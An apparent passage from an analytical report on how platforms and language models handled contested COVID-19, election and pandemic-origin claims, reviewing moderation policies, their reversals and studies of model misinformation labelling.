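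Journalists and fact-checkers were making corrections at about the same time. In February 2020, a Washington Post headline accused Senator Tom Cotton of repeating a conspiracy theory "that was already debunked". *The Media's Lab Leak Debacle* (Soave, 2021) reports that the newspaper rewrote the headline to call it a "fringe theory that scientists have disputed". PolitiFact withdrew a September 2020 fact-check that had given its worst rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that scientists had made the virus in a laboratory. Its editors explained that the rating relied on an assertion by experts that was now more widely disputed. Both corrections changed a verdict of "refuted" to something closer to "open" or "unsupported", without endorsing the original claim.

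Facebook's published policy on the origin of the virus covered only the claim that people had made it. A post suggesting that a natural virus had accidentally escaped from a laboratory did not break the rule as written. Facebook's announcements contain no figures showing whether moderators and software observed that distinction. News reports, such as Axios' *Resurgence of "conspiracy theories" humbles misinformation police*, often described the policy as a ban on the "lab leak" theory, and a user who had read the headlines could easily have concluded that the whole subject was off limits.

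The man-made claim also fitted poorly with Facebook's own test of "imminent physical harm". Someone who believes that vaccines are toxic may refuse one, which is a clear route to harm, but it is much less clear how a belief about the virus's origin would lead to it. Some people feared that talk of a laboratory would encourage attacks on Asian Americans, an argument Soave quotes from a public health professor in 2021. Soave replies that the rival theory, that the virus came from a live-animal market, could be used against Asian people just as easily. Because the truth of the claim was in doubt and the link to harm was weak, removal was hard to justify even on the information available in February 2021. Facebook could have left the claim to its fact-checkers, whose ratings led to labels and reduced distribution rather than removal.

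In early 2020 Twitter banned the account of Zero Hedge, a financial blog, after it published an article linking a scientist at the Wuhan Institute of Virology to the outbreak. Axios reports that Twitter restored the account months later and called the suspension an error. Twitter kept its own policy when Facebook changed its rule in May 2021, according to Global News.

### Election claims and the certification of results

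YouTube announced in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) that, from 9 December, it would remove new videos alleging that widespread fraud or errors had changed the result of that year's presidential election. It already banned such claims about past presidential elections, but had allowed them about the 2020 election while officials were still counting votes in November. It changed this once the legal deadline for states to settle disputes over their results had passed, on 8 December, and enough states had certified their counts to determine the winner. The rule did not cover videos uploaded earlier, and news reports and commentary could stay up if they gave enough context.

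YouTube's rule was better designed than the one for the virus's origin because it depended on certification. Certification has a date that anyone can look up, and it follows a process in which losing candidates can ask for recounts and go to court. YouTube allowed the same sentence on 8 December and banned it on 9 December, for a reason it stated before enforcing the ban. Certification is still an official act and not evidence about fraud, so the rule relied on the counts, audits and court cases behind the certification being sound.

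Twitter relied more on labels. It reported that between 27 October and 11 November 2020 it labelled about 300,000 tweets about the election as disputed and potentially misleading.

### The Hunter Biden laptop story

The best-known election case concerned a news story about a candidate's son, not a claim about votes. On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop. It reported that Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden, had left the laptop at a repair shop. One email suggested that, while Joe Biden was vice-president, Hunter had introduced him to an adviser to Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company that was paying Hunter to sit on its board.

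Twitter blocked users from posting links to the story and locked the newspaper's account, citing its rule against sharing hacked material. Facebook reduced the story's distribution while it waited for fact-checkers to review it. US officials had been warning the companies to expect foreign hackers to leak stolen documents before the election, so they had some reason to be suspicious. But neither company had established that anyone had hacked or forged the emails. Twitter narrowed its rule and allowed the links again within days, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later apologised.

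Later evidence supported the story's account of where the material came from. In 2022, two security experts working for the Washington Post used cryptographic signatures to authenticate thousands of emails from a copy of the laptop's drive, though they could not verify most of the data on it. Federal prosecutors used the laptop itself as evidence when they tried Hunter Biden on gun charges in 2024. The story's larger suggestion, that Joe Biden had used his office to help his son's business, remains unproven. Soave, who uses the case to argue against policing misinformation at all, makes a similar distinction between the information underlying the story and its conclusions.

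Twitter applied its rule against hacked material, which genuine documents can break, and Facebook acted before anyone had reached a verdict. The case is therefore not an example of a platform labelling a true story false. Anyone using it to test a language model would have to choose among asking "Are these emails genuine?", "Did someone steal them?" and "Did Joe Biden act corruptly?" These questions had different answers in October 2020, and all three were open to some degree.

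### How much the platforms removed

Twitter published more figures than most companies. It had removed about 8,400 tweets under its COVID-19 rules by 1 March 2021, when it introduced strikes. By mid-2021 it had removed 43,010 items and suspended 1,496 accounts. Fox Business' *Twitter ends COVID-19 misinformation policy after Musk promises 'general amnesty'* reported totals of 97,674 items and 11,230 accounts by September 2022. Suspensions rose more than sevenfold in little over a year, as expected with strikes accumulating.

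These figures often appear beside a much larger one, the 11.7 million accounts that Twitter "challenged". Twitter explained that most of these challenges were automatic anti-spam checks on accounts posting about COVID-19 and had little to do with whether anyone's claims were false.

In the second half of 2020, Twitter removed 3.8 million tweets for breaking its rules, but only 3,846 of them, about one in a thousand, under its COVID-19 policy. Facebook reported more than 12 million removals from Facebook and Instagram for misinformation that could cause imminent physical harm.

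These totals count all actions, without separating out the mistaken ones. New America's *A Year Into the Pandemic, We Still Don't Know How Well Platforms* reported that a year into the pandemic, only Twitter and TikTok had published any data on their efforts. Many false claims also stayed up. GBH's *Twitter will no longer enforce its COVID misinformation policy* (2022) noted that when Twitter stopped enforcing its policy, reporters could still find posts promoting bogus home remedies.

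### Whether removal worked

The most detailed study of Facebook's policy is *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, by Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023). They sorted 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines into pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine. From a year of earlier data, they projected how many posts and reactions each kind would have had if nothing had changed in November 2020, when Facebook began its removals. They then compared the projections with the actual figures up to February 2022. The pro-vaccine pages served as a comparison, since news about vaccines should affect both sides.

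The number of posts was about 51% below the projection on anti-vaccine pages, 68% below in anti-vaccine groups and 28% below on pro-vaccine pages. By the end, 37 anti-vaccine pages and 12 pro-vaccine pages were gone. The researchers conclude that Facebook removed pro-vaccine content as well. The 28% figure doesn't measure wrongful removals, because page owners may have posted less. The researchers also could not rule out that some pro-vaccine pages carried sensational stories of vaccine harm.

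Although there were fewer posts, engagement (total likes, shares, comments and other reactions) did not fall significantly on anti-vaccine pages. In anti-vaccine groups it was 33% above the projection, though not significantly different from the trend in pro-vaccine groups. An earlier version of the study, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), described engagement as having repeatedly "recovered" to its old level. The published version is rightly more cautious, since its estimate for the pages is compatible with anything from a 72% fall to a 90% rise. The study therefore gives no evidence that the policy reduced engagement, but it does not show that the policy had no effect on it.

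The remaining material also got worse in some respects. A larger share of posts on anti-vaccine pages were about severe reactions supposedly caused by COVID-19 vaccines, and the pages linked more often to platforms with looser rules. The researchers suggest that determined users found new routes to the same content through Facebook's pages, groups and news feed. They also suggest that page owners favoured new claims that fact-checkers had not yet debunked. If so, a rule based on a list of refuted claims may push people towards unsettled claims, which are the hardest for moderators to judge.

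A milder policy, which Facebook had introduced in March 2019, may have worked better. It lowered the ranking of pages that spread vaccine misinformation but did not remove them. RT Magazine describes a study of 172 pages in which this policy moderately reduced likes on anti-vaccine posts. The two studies cover different periods, one of them during a pandemic, so comparing them cannot show that lowering a page's ranking works better than removing it.

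*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined over 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets after the removals began. But the share from all vaccine-sceptical communities rose from roughly 25% to 60%, and their tweets spread further, from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. Communities close to the suspended accounts seem to have filled the gap.

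These figures do not show that moderation made matters worse, and the researchers do not claim that it did. The share would also rise if vaccinated people lost interest and stopped tweeting about vaccination while opponents of vaccine mandates continued. The researchers consider it implausible that some event affected only the sceptics and hid a real success of moderation, but a slow loss of interest on one side seems more plausible. They also acknowledge that McCabe and colleagues found the opposite result, that Twitter reduced misinformation by removing 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The results differ partly because that study did not follow several separate communities or measure long-term effects.

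These results mostly lower the estimate of B, the term in the decision threshold for the harm prevented by acting on a false claim. Removing one copy of a claim achieves little if readers find the same claim elsewhere within days. The results are weaker evidence about labels, because both platforms used several measures at once and these studies concentrated on removals and suspensions.

### How the companies abandoned the rules

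Twitter was the first of the three to stop enforcing its COVID-19 policy, on 23 November 2022, the month after Elon Musk bought the company. It announced the change in a single line on its website and did not say that any banned claim had turned out to be true. In 2021 the US Surgeon General's office had presented the policy as an example for other companies to follow, according to WKBW's *Twitter says it won't enforce its COVID-19 misinformation policy*. X has since relied mainly on Community Notes, which shows a correction under a post only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

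In 2022, before changing its policy, Meta asked the Oversight Board whether to keep removing COVID-19 claims or switch to labels, reduced distribution or fact-checking. Meta had set up the Board, a panel of outside experts, to review its moderation decisions. In April 2023 the Board advised Meta to continue removing false and dangerous claims for as long as the WHO considered COVID-19 a global emergency. It also asked Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims on its list, consulting a wider range of experts and following a published timetable, and to disclose any role governments had played in its decisions.

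The reassessment never took place. The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May, about two weeks after the Board's advice. Meta replied in June that the conditions for worldwide removal no longer held, so it would not review the claims one by one. It would remove them only in countries that still had an emergency, and only when someone brought a post to its attention. Meta therefore never published which of the 80 claims it still considered false, a list that would have helped anyone now comparing a model's judgements with the platform's.

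Meta accepted one recommendation that bears directly on contested claims. It agreed to explain that "false" meant false according to the best evidence available when it last reviewed the policy. The label therefore reflects the evidence at the time of that review, not at the time of the post. Without regular reviews, a claim could stay on the list long after the evidence had changed.

YouTube ended its rule on the 2020 election on 2 June 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) still calls the claims of widespread fraud "false". The company's reason for ending the rule was that removing such claims could restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". YouTube had therefore changed its estimates of B and C but not its view of the evidence, unlike Facebook,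 which had changed its view of the evidence on the man-made virus claim. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reports that a spokesperson, when asked how YouTube had reached this conclusion, only referred reporters back to the announcement. YouTube kept its bans on misleading people about when, where and how to vote, and on false claims that could discourage them from voting.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users, similar to those on X. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The decision went further than the 2023 change because fact-checkers had handled the claims that Meta labelled but did not remove.

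In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, offered creators a chance to return if their channels had been terminated for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules that no longer applied. The Daily Record's *YouTube to reinstate creators banned for COVID-19 misinformation* (2025) reported that Alphabet made the offer in a letter answering subpoenas from the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Alphabet called YouTube's reliance on health authorities "well-intentioned" but said it should never have come "at the expense of public debate". Alphabet also said the Biden administration had pressed it over users' posts.

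Democrats on the committee disputed that account. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to YouTube's chief executive that Alphabet's letter "reads like a coerced confession" and could not be reconciled with the testimony of 20 Alphabet employees. Both letters come from parties to a political dispute. Alphabet's letter is good evidence of what the company decided in 2025, but poor evidence of why it removed particular videos in 2021.

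By late 2025, all three companies had dropped or stopped enforcing most of their special rules on the pandemic and the 2020 election. They had kept some narrower rules, such as YouTube's on voting procedures and Meta's on dangerous "miracle" cures. Companies revise such rules often, and these announcements do not establish exactly what each company enforces in late 2026. A model asked to apply a platform's current rules should have their text in its policy prompt, because many of the rules it learned in training may no longer exist.

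### Whether deference was a mistake

Soave argues that deference to officials and leading newspapers suppressed legitimate debate. He says "misinformation" came to include claims that were merely unproven or politically unwelcome, and that officials made serious errors themselves, such as the CDC's advice to scrub surfaces and the early advice against masks. His article is an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, and its claim that partisanship defines the whole effort goes well beyond his examples. But Facebook's ban on claims that the virus was man-made supports his narrower point about deference. Health agencies had no decisive evidence on the virus's origin, so Facebook had little expertise to defer to.

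The case for deferring to health agencies is strongest for the early months of the pandemic, when a company's alternatives were to trust its own staff's reading of a few hurried studies or to leave everything up. Meta defends its choice by saying that far less was known at the time and that false claims could increase people's exposure to the virus. Most of the claims on the published lists were and still are false, such as the claims that drinking bleach cures COVID-19, that 5G masts cause it, and that vaccines cause autism. The Oversight Board criticised Meta's procedures but still advised it to keep removing such claims during the emergency.

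Both assessments can be largely right, because they concern different entries on the same lists. If 75 of the 80 claims on a list were plainly false, the list would be 94% accurate, but the other five could still be the ones that most needed open discussion. The emergency also became a weaker excuse as time passed. Facebook added the claim that the virus was man-made more than a year after the outbreak began, when it had had ample time to check whether the evidence justified removal. It would have done better to keep deferring to health agencies on dangerous treatments, and to use a context note, at most, where the agencies lacked evidence.

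Deferring to health agencies also works only while they follow the evidence. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, but the WHO did not change its position. If a rule worded like YouTube's had applied to all vaccines, an American video could have broken it by saying either that vaccines cause autism, which contradicted the WHO, or that they do not, which contradicted the CDC.

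## How models label open questions such as the pandemic's origin

Public evidence does not settle where COVID-19 came from. A rule that moderators should follow official bodies also fails on this question, because those bodies disagree. Since April 2025 the White House has said on its website that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known outbreak occurred. In June 2025 an advisory group to the WHO reported that the available evidence suggests that the virus came from animals.

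### Where the origin question stands

Most serious proposals for the pandemic's origin fall under one of two hypotheses. The first is that the virus passed to people from wild or farmed animals, which virologists call spillover or zoonosis. The second is that research caused the first infection, for example if a scientist caught the virus from a sample. US intelligence agencies have been divided between the two since 2021. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart quotes an internal memo of 17 January 2025 that gives their positions. Hart favours the laboratory hypothesis but also quotes the passages that count against it.

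| Body | More likely cause of the first infection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate, since 2021 |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low, a new judgement in the 2025 memo |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural contact with an animal | Low in 2021 |

"Low confidence" means that the analysts have thin or fragmentary information, so counting three bodies on one side and five on the other is a poor guide to which side is right. According to another memo that Hart quotes, from October 2023, evidence that a Chinese laboratory held the virus or a close relative would significantly support a laboratory origin. Nobody has published such evidence. The US government released more files in June 2026, but the agencies still had no definitive conclusion (Çebi Demir, 2026, *US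 intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*).

The WHO's advisory group, a panel of outside scientists, found that the weight of the available evidence favoured spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. It could not properly investigate a laboratory accident or rule one out, because China had not supplied the material it asked for, including viral sequences from early patients and information about safety at Wuhan's laboratories.

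The case for spillover starts with the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many of the earliest known patients had worked there, shopped there or lived nearby. Swabs that Chinese investigators took at the market in early 2020 contained the virus, and some also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it and pass it on. Sceptics reply that doctors may have found these patients because they were looking for links to the market, and that infected people could have brought the virus in. Nobody has found an animal that was infected before the outbreak, though the market's live raccoon dogs were gone before anyone could test them. *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 statement by virologists, calls both hypotheses plausible but says spillover has the strongest supporting evidence.

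The case for a laboratory accident starts with the fact that Wuhan has a leading centre of research on bat coronaviruses but is more than 1,000 kilometres from where the virus's closest known relatives live. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, quantifies this argument. He compares spillover of any kind with an accident in one specific line of research, which a team including the Wuhan Institute of Virology proposed in 2018. The team wanted to combine parts of related coronaviruses and see which changes helped the viruses grow in cells and in mice with a human-like receptor. The US defence research agency refused to fund the proposal, but Weissman thinks similar work probably went ahead.

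He uses Bayes' rule, in which

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if research caused it ÷ probability of the evidence if spillover did)

Weissman estimates the chance of a spillover at 1 in 20 per year, because this family of viruses had caused one earlier human epidemic, SARS, in about 20 years. For a research accident, he multiplies a 0.8 chance that the work went ahead, a 0.1 chance that it produced a highly transmissible virus and a 0.1 chance per year that the virus escaped. This gives starting odds of about 7 to 1 against research. He puts the chance that the first outbreak would be in Wuhan at 0.8 for a research accident and 0.01 for a spillover, the latter because the city has about 1% of the region's urban population. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of these chances, 80, gives about 11 to 1 in favour of research, which he lowers to 5 to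 1 to allow for doubt about the starting odds. He then raises the odds by a factor of at least 3.5 because Chinese scientists found no animal host in more than 80,000 samples. After adding the virus's early evolution and two features of its genome, he concludes that the odds strongly favour research.

Weissman's paper shows every step, so readers can see how much its result depends on rough guesses. If the two chances of 0.1 were each 0.03, the odds of 11 to 1 would fall to about even. Weissman says that the chance of making such a transmissible virus is the biggest uncertainty in his starting odds, and that earlier Bayesian analyses reached widely different results. His paper is a serious argument for one side, but it has not settled the question. It also concerns a virus that scientists had modified, and in 2021 most US agencies thought such modification unlikely.

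The pandemic's origin is therefore still an open question in December 2026, and it would be equally wrong for a model to label as "false" a post saying that the virus came from a market or one saying that it escaped from a laboratory. A fair model would also treat a post claiming that scientists have proved the market account the same way as a post claiming that they have proved the laboratory account. Researchers could check this by giving the model both posts.

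### How models have answered origin questions

No published experiment appears to have tested how current models label posts about the virus's origin. A few similar studies used different tasks.

The oldest study, *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy*, questioned ChatGPT in early 2023. The researchers asked it twice whether the virus was man-made, and both times it replied that most scientists thought the virus was natural. This was a fair report of expert opinion, but one reply overstated the evidence by adding that the virus had "most likely" reached people through a pangolin, which nobody had established.

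In *Just Asking Questions* (2026), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues describe posing as a casually curious user in late 2024 and asking seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, including that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks and that Democrats had created a hurricane. The chatbots differed markedly in how much they pushed back, and the same chatbot could be firm on one theory and lax on another. None of the theories concerned the pandemic's origin. The study shows how chatbots handle claims that deserve rejection, but a chatbot that rejected all nine might also reject a claim that is still open.

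*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) included the pandemic's origin among its 24 topics. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements and then rated how far they agreed with each one. When the researchers named no author, average agreement was above 90%. On the pandemic's origin, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% for statements presented as its own and about 94.5% to 94.8% for statements presented as coming from the other models. These figures mostly show that models agree with model-written statements. They do not show which hypothesis the statements favoured, or whether any model would have called the rival hypothesis misinformation.

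In the same experiment, all four models gave a statement a lower agreement score when the prompt said that "a person from China" had written it. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese author should hold the Chinese government's view. The effect was weaker for statements about COVID-19. However, moderation prompts sometimes include the author's country, so the same claim about a Wuhan laboratory might receive different labels depending on who posts it. Researchers could easily test this.

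### Claims with a hedge attached

People who write about open questions often hedge with phrases such as "may have" or "I believe". At best, they use these phrases to convey honestly how uncertain the evidence is. Hedging can also make a refuted claim look respectable, so a moderator has to decide how much weight to give it.

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, measured how much difference it makes to three small models: GPT-4o mini, LLaMA3 and DeepSeek-v2. They started with 211 false claims about climate change from an existing dataset. For each model, they kept only the claims that it had correctly called false, which left between 110 and 181. They then reworded each claim in six ways:

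- as a possibility ("may")
- as a probability ("could")
- as a conditional ("if")
- as a belief ("I believe" or "it is thought")
- as a question
- with a vague appeal to unnamed sources

Each model judged every new sentence five times, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

Rewording changed the verdict from false to not-false in about a quarter of cases (25% for GPT-4o mini, 24% for LLaMA3 and 28% for DeepSeek-v2). Five of the six wordings had similar effects, but belief wordings changed roughly half of the verdicts.

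The researchers do not call these changes mistakes. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is a true sentence because it describes what people believe. They also counted every answer other than "false" as not-false, including answers in which the model only repeated the question. They began only with claims that the models had already called false, so verdicts could change only from "false" to not-false. Without true claims for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether hedging makes models worse at telling true claims from false ones or just less likely to say "false".

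In a second test, the researchers asked each model to estimate, on a scale up to 100, how often people make statements like the reworded ones. Models were more likely to have dropped their "false" verdict when their estimate was higher. For GPT-4o mini, an estimate 10 points higher was associated with roughly double the odds of dropping the verdict. The correlation was much weaker for the other two models, and it does not show that familiarity caused the change. If familiarity did cause it, popular claims, including many contested ones, would get an undeserved advantage.

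A model can fact-check a claim when asked only whether the user believes it. Euronews (2025) described a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which a researcher told Anthropic's Claude 3.5 that they believed the Chinese government had lent dragons to zoos, then asked whether they believed this. Claude replied that the researcher clearly did not, because the claim was incorrect.

A "false" label is wrong for a post saying "I believe the virus came from a lab", whether the model reads it as a statement about the author's belief, which is probably sincere, or about the virus's origin, which is an open question. "I believe vaccines cause autism" is harder. The author may well believe it, but readers will take the post as a claim about vaccines, and adding "I believe" should not exempt it from a label. A policy prompt should therefore tell the model to judge the claim readers will take away,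 and to count a hedge in the author's favour only when the evidence is uncertain.

### Reasoning models that check too much

Hedges made small models less likely to say "false". Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, found the opposite bias in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They asked several large models for a verdict and a step-by-step explanation on claims from a set of 316,000 that fact-checkers had already judged real or fake. The reasoning models caught more of the fake claims but were also too quick to call claims fake. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did worse overall than models of similar size without extended reasoning.

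The researchers call the cause "over-verification". Reasoning models run more checks on each claim, and they tend to call a claim fake if any one check suggests it is. Suppose each check has an independent 3% chance of wrongly going against a true claim, and one bad result is enough for a "fake" verdict. The model would then call about 11% of true claims fake with 4 checks and about 31% with 12.

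Many of the checks contributed little. The researchers removed steps from the explanations one at a time and measured how each removal changed another model's confidence in the verdict. Even in explanations that reached the correct answer, about 43% of the steps had lowered that model's confidence in it. Over-verification could plausibly explain the bias, but the evidence comes from comparing models that also differ in their training. A firmer test would vary the number of checks a single model runs on the same claims.

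The two findings are compatible, because a single model could call too many plainly worded claims fake and still fail to flag hedged ones. Van de Sande and colleagues measured how models respond when the wording of a refuted claim changes, while Wang and colleagues measured which mistakes models make on claims as people wrote them. The first experiment also used small models from 2024, and the second used much larger ones.

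Neither study included open claims, but over-verification could be especially harmful there. Every account of the pandemic's origin fails at least one check, because nobody has found the infected animal or a laboratory record of the virus. A model that took one failed check as proof of falsehood would label both the animal and laboratory hypotheses fake, even though one of them is very probably true. Hedged wording might prevent that label, but because of the phrasing rather than the evidence. Researchers could test how the two effects combine by giving one model supported, open and refuted claims, each in plain and hedged wording, and varying how long it reasons.

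Being unable to verify a personal story is a particularly weak reason to flag it as misinformation. In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) checked health posts on Reddit that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had flagged as misinformation. They found that 9 of 88 flags in one collection and 11 of 72 in another were mistaken, including some on personal experiences that the model had labelled unverifiable.

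### When the test set decides the result

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared how four OpenAI models and 25 student volunteers judged whether social media posts contained misinformation. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason step by step, agreed with the dataset's labels 67.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the students. The models had the most trouble with sarcasm and the intent of a post's author. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to accuracy on simple tasks but less reliable on posts that depended on context.

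However, 88% of the posts carried a misinformation label. A program that called every post misinformation would have been 88% accurate, well above both the model and the students. If the study's other score, F1, treats misinformation as the category to find, the published figures imply that the model flagged about a third of the factual posts and the students nearly half. In that case, the students' small lead may reflect a greater readiness to flag posts, which raises accuracy when most posts carry the label. The study is therefore weak evidence that people are better than models at identifying misinformation, and newer models may perform quite differently.

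The test's labels also limit what it can measure. They came from MuMiN, a dataset that links posts to fact-checkers' verdicts. A model scored against such a dataset is marked correct when it agrees with the original verdict, even if the fact-checker was wrong or the evidence has since changed.

A disputed paper about doctors shows how a doubtful misinformation label can end up in published research. *Communication of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media by Physicians in the US* (Sule, DaCosta and colleagues, 2023), published in the American Medical Association's journal *JAMA Network Open*, identified 52 doctors and researchers who had spread misinformation between January 2021 and May 2022. Sule and colleagues read and sorted the posts themselves, without language models. Most of the posts concerned vaccines, drugs or masks, but under "other misinformation" they included the claim that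 the virus originated in a laboratory in China, which they wrote "contradicted scientific evidence at the time".

Soave (2023), in *The Lab Leak Theory Still Counts as Misinformation in a New Study*, objected that the evidence on the pandemic's origin had been ambiguous, and that the FBI and the Department of Energy now favoured a laboratory origin. Hoeg, a doctor, criticised the study on Substack and wrote that she would have sent the journal a letter, but that it does not accept letters.

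Sule and colleagues had already acknowledged the two agencies' view, but argued that scientific evidence and a June 2023 intelligence report favoured an animal origin. For the scientific evidence, they cited *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* (Alwine, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023). Yet that review says the origin is in dispute mainly because scientists lack access to some of the relevant data. In the intelligence report, the agencies remained divided and still considered both origins plausible.

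The label also seems not to meet the paper's own definition. A claim about preventing or treating COVID-19 counted as misinformation if CDC guidance either contradicted it or did not support it. On any other topic, including the virus's origin, the scientific evidence had to contradict the claim. In 2021 it would have been defensible to call a laboratory accident unsupported, but a lack of evidence for one did not contradict it. Even virologists who favoured spillover called a laboratory origin plausible.

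Soave's criticism is right on this point, but he overstates his case. He wrote that reports of Wuhan scientists being the first people to catch COVID-19 would make a laboratory leak "all but certain". According to the June 2023 intelligence report, several of the institute's researchers were ill in late 2019, but other diseases could explain their symptoms.

The category also mixed very different claims. Some of the quoted doctors said the pandemic was planned, which the evidence doesn't support. Another complained that officials had treated people who asked about a laboratory leak as conspiracy theorists. A dataset that labelled all of these "misinformation" would lose the distinction. It might also lose the date of each claim, which matters because Facebook stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made partway through the study period.

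Nobody appears to have used these posts to test a model, but the same problem could arise with any collection of old verdicts. PolitiFact withdrew its "Pants on Fire" rating of a laboratory-origin claim in 2021, but a dataset that already included the rating would keep it until somebody corrected it. Suppose 4 of the 100 claims in a test are open questions that an old fact-check called false. A model that describes those 4 as unresolved and judges the other 96 correctly will score 96%, which is lower than the 100% scored by a model that has memorised the fact-checks.

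Old labels can also shape a model's training. Wang and colleagues used large models to write explanations to train smaller models. They discarded every explanation whose verdict differed from the stored label, and every answer other than "real" or "fake". This is a sensible way to remove mistakes when the labels are right. But if an open claim is wrongly labelled fake, the smaller model learns only from arguments that the claim is fake.

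To fix this, datasets should record the date of each judgement, the evidence behind it and whether the claim was refuted or merely unsupported. Someone would also have to recheck the contested entries from time to time, which is slow, but only a small share of the claims should need it.

### Debate in place of a single adviser

A model could also help people judge a disputed claim by presenting the arguments without giving a verdict. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 whose true-or-false answers experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

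The 68 human judges were Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics. Each judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using sources, and the judge could question them. In the other condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. The judges then gave a final verdict.

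| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points. Its advantage over a single adviser was large for mainstream judges but small enough to be due to chance for sceptics. Much of the difference came from mainstream judges who started with the correct answer. The adviser talked them out of it in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

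A single adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak comparison for debate, though. In the study, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the correct answer and about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. An adviser that was correct about 70% of the time would therefore have matched debate, if judges responded to it the same way. Debate looks most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, which is often the case with contested claims.

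The judges were also too confident under both methods. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 with the single adviser. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the judges did after a debate.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models. GPT-4o on its own was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. It was right 78.5% of the time when it played one of the human participants, with that person's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew this. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so the evidence that debate helps people comes entirely from COVID-19 claims.

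This evidence does not show that debate would work for the pandemic's origin. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen out claims whose answers depended heavily on the date, and every remaining claim had a correct answer. On an open question, the winning side may just be the one that argues better. Researchers cannot score accuracy there, but they could measure whether judges finish with less extreme confidence and can state the best evidence against their own view. A moderator might not need a winner. On a post about the virus's origin, a context note could present the strongest argument from each side, which would be more useful than a verdict.

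## Vaccine claims when official advice changes

Official bodies disagree about the pandemic's origin partly because the evidence is thin. The evidence on vaccines is usually much better, but a health agency's advice can still lag behind it, or change when the evidence has not. A model that labels vaccine claims therefore needs a rule for whether to follow the evidence or the advice when they conflict.

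During the pandemic, several agencies denied or doubted claims about COVID-19 vaccines that turned out to be at least partly true. In November 2025, by contrast, the CDC cast doubt on a conclusion that decades of research support.

### Whether vaccinated people could spread the virus

The first trials of COVID-19 vaccines measured whether vaccinated people fell ill, not whether they infected others. In late March 2021, a CDC study of about 4,000 health care and other essential workers found that two doses of an mRNA vaccine (the type made by Pfizer and Moderna) prevented about 90% of infections. The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, then told a television interviewer that the agency's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". This overstated the findings, because some vaccinated workers still caught the virus and the study did not check whether they passed it on. Within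 days, a CDC spokesperson said that Walensky had been speaking broadly and that the evidence on spread was unclear.

In July 2021 an outbreak of the delta variant in Provincetown, Massachusetts, infected 469 residents of the state, about three-quarters of them fully vaccinated. Samples from the vaccinated people contained about as much virus as samples from unvaccinated people. Because of delta, the CDC advised vaccinated people in badly affected areas on 27 July to wear masks indoors again.

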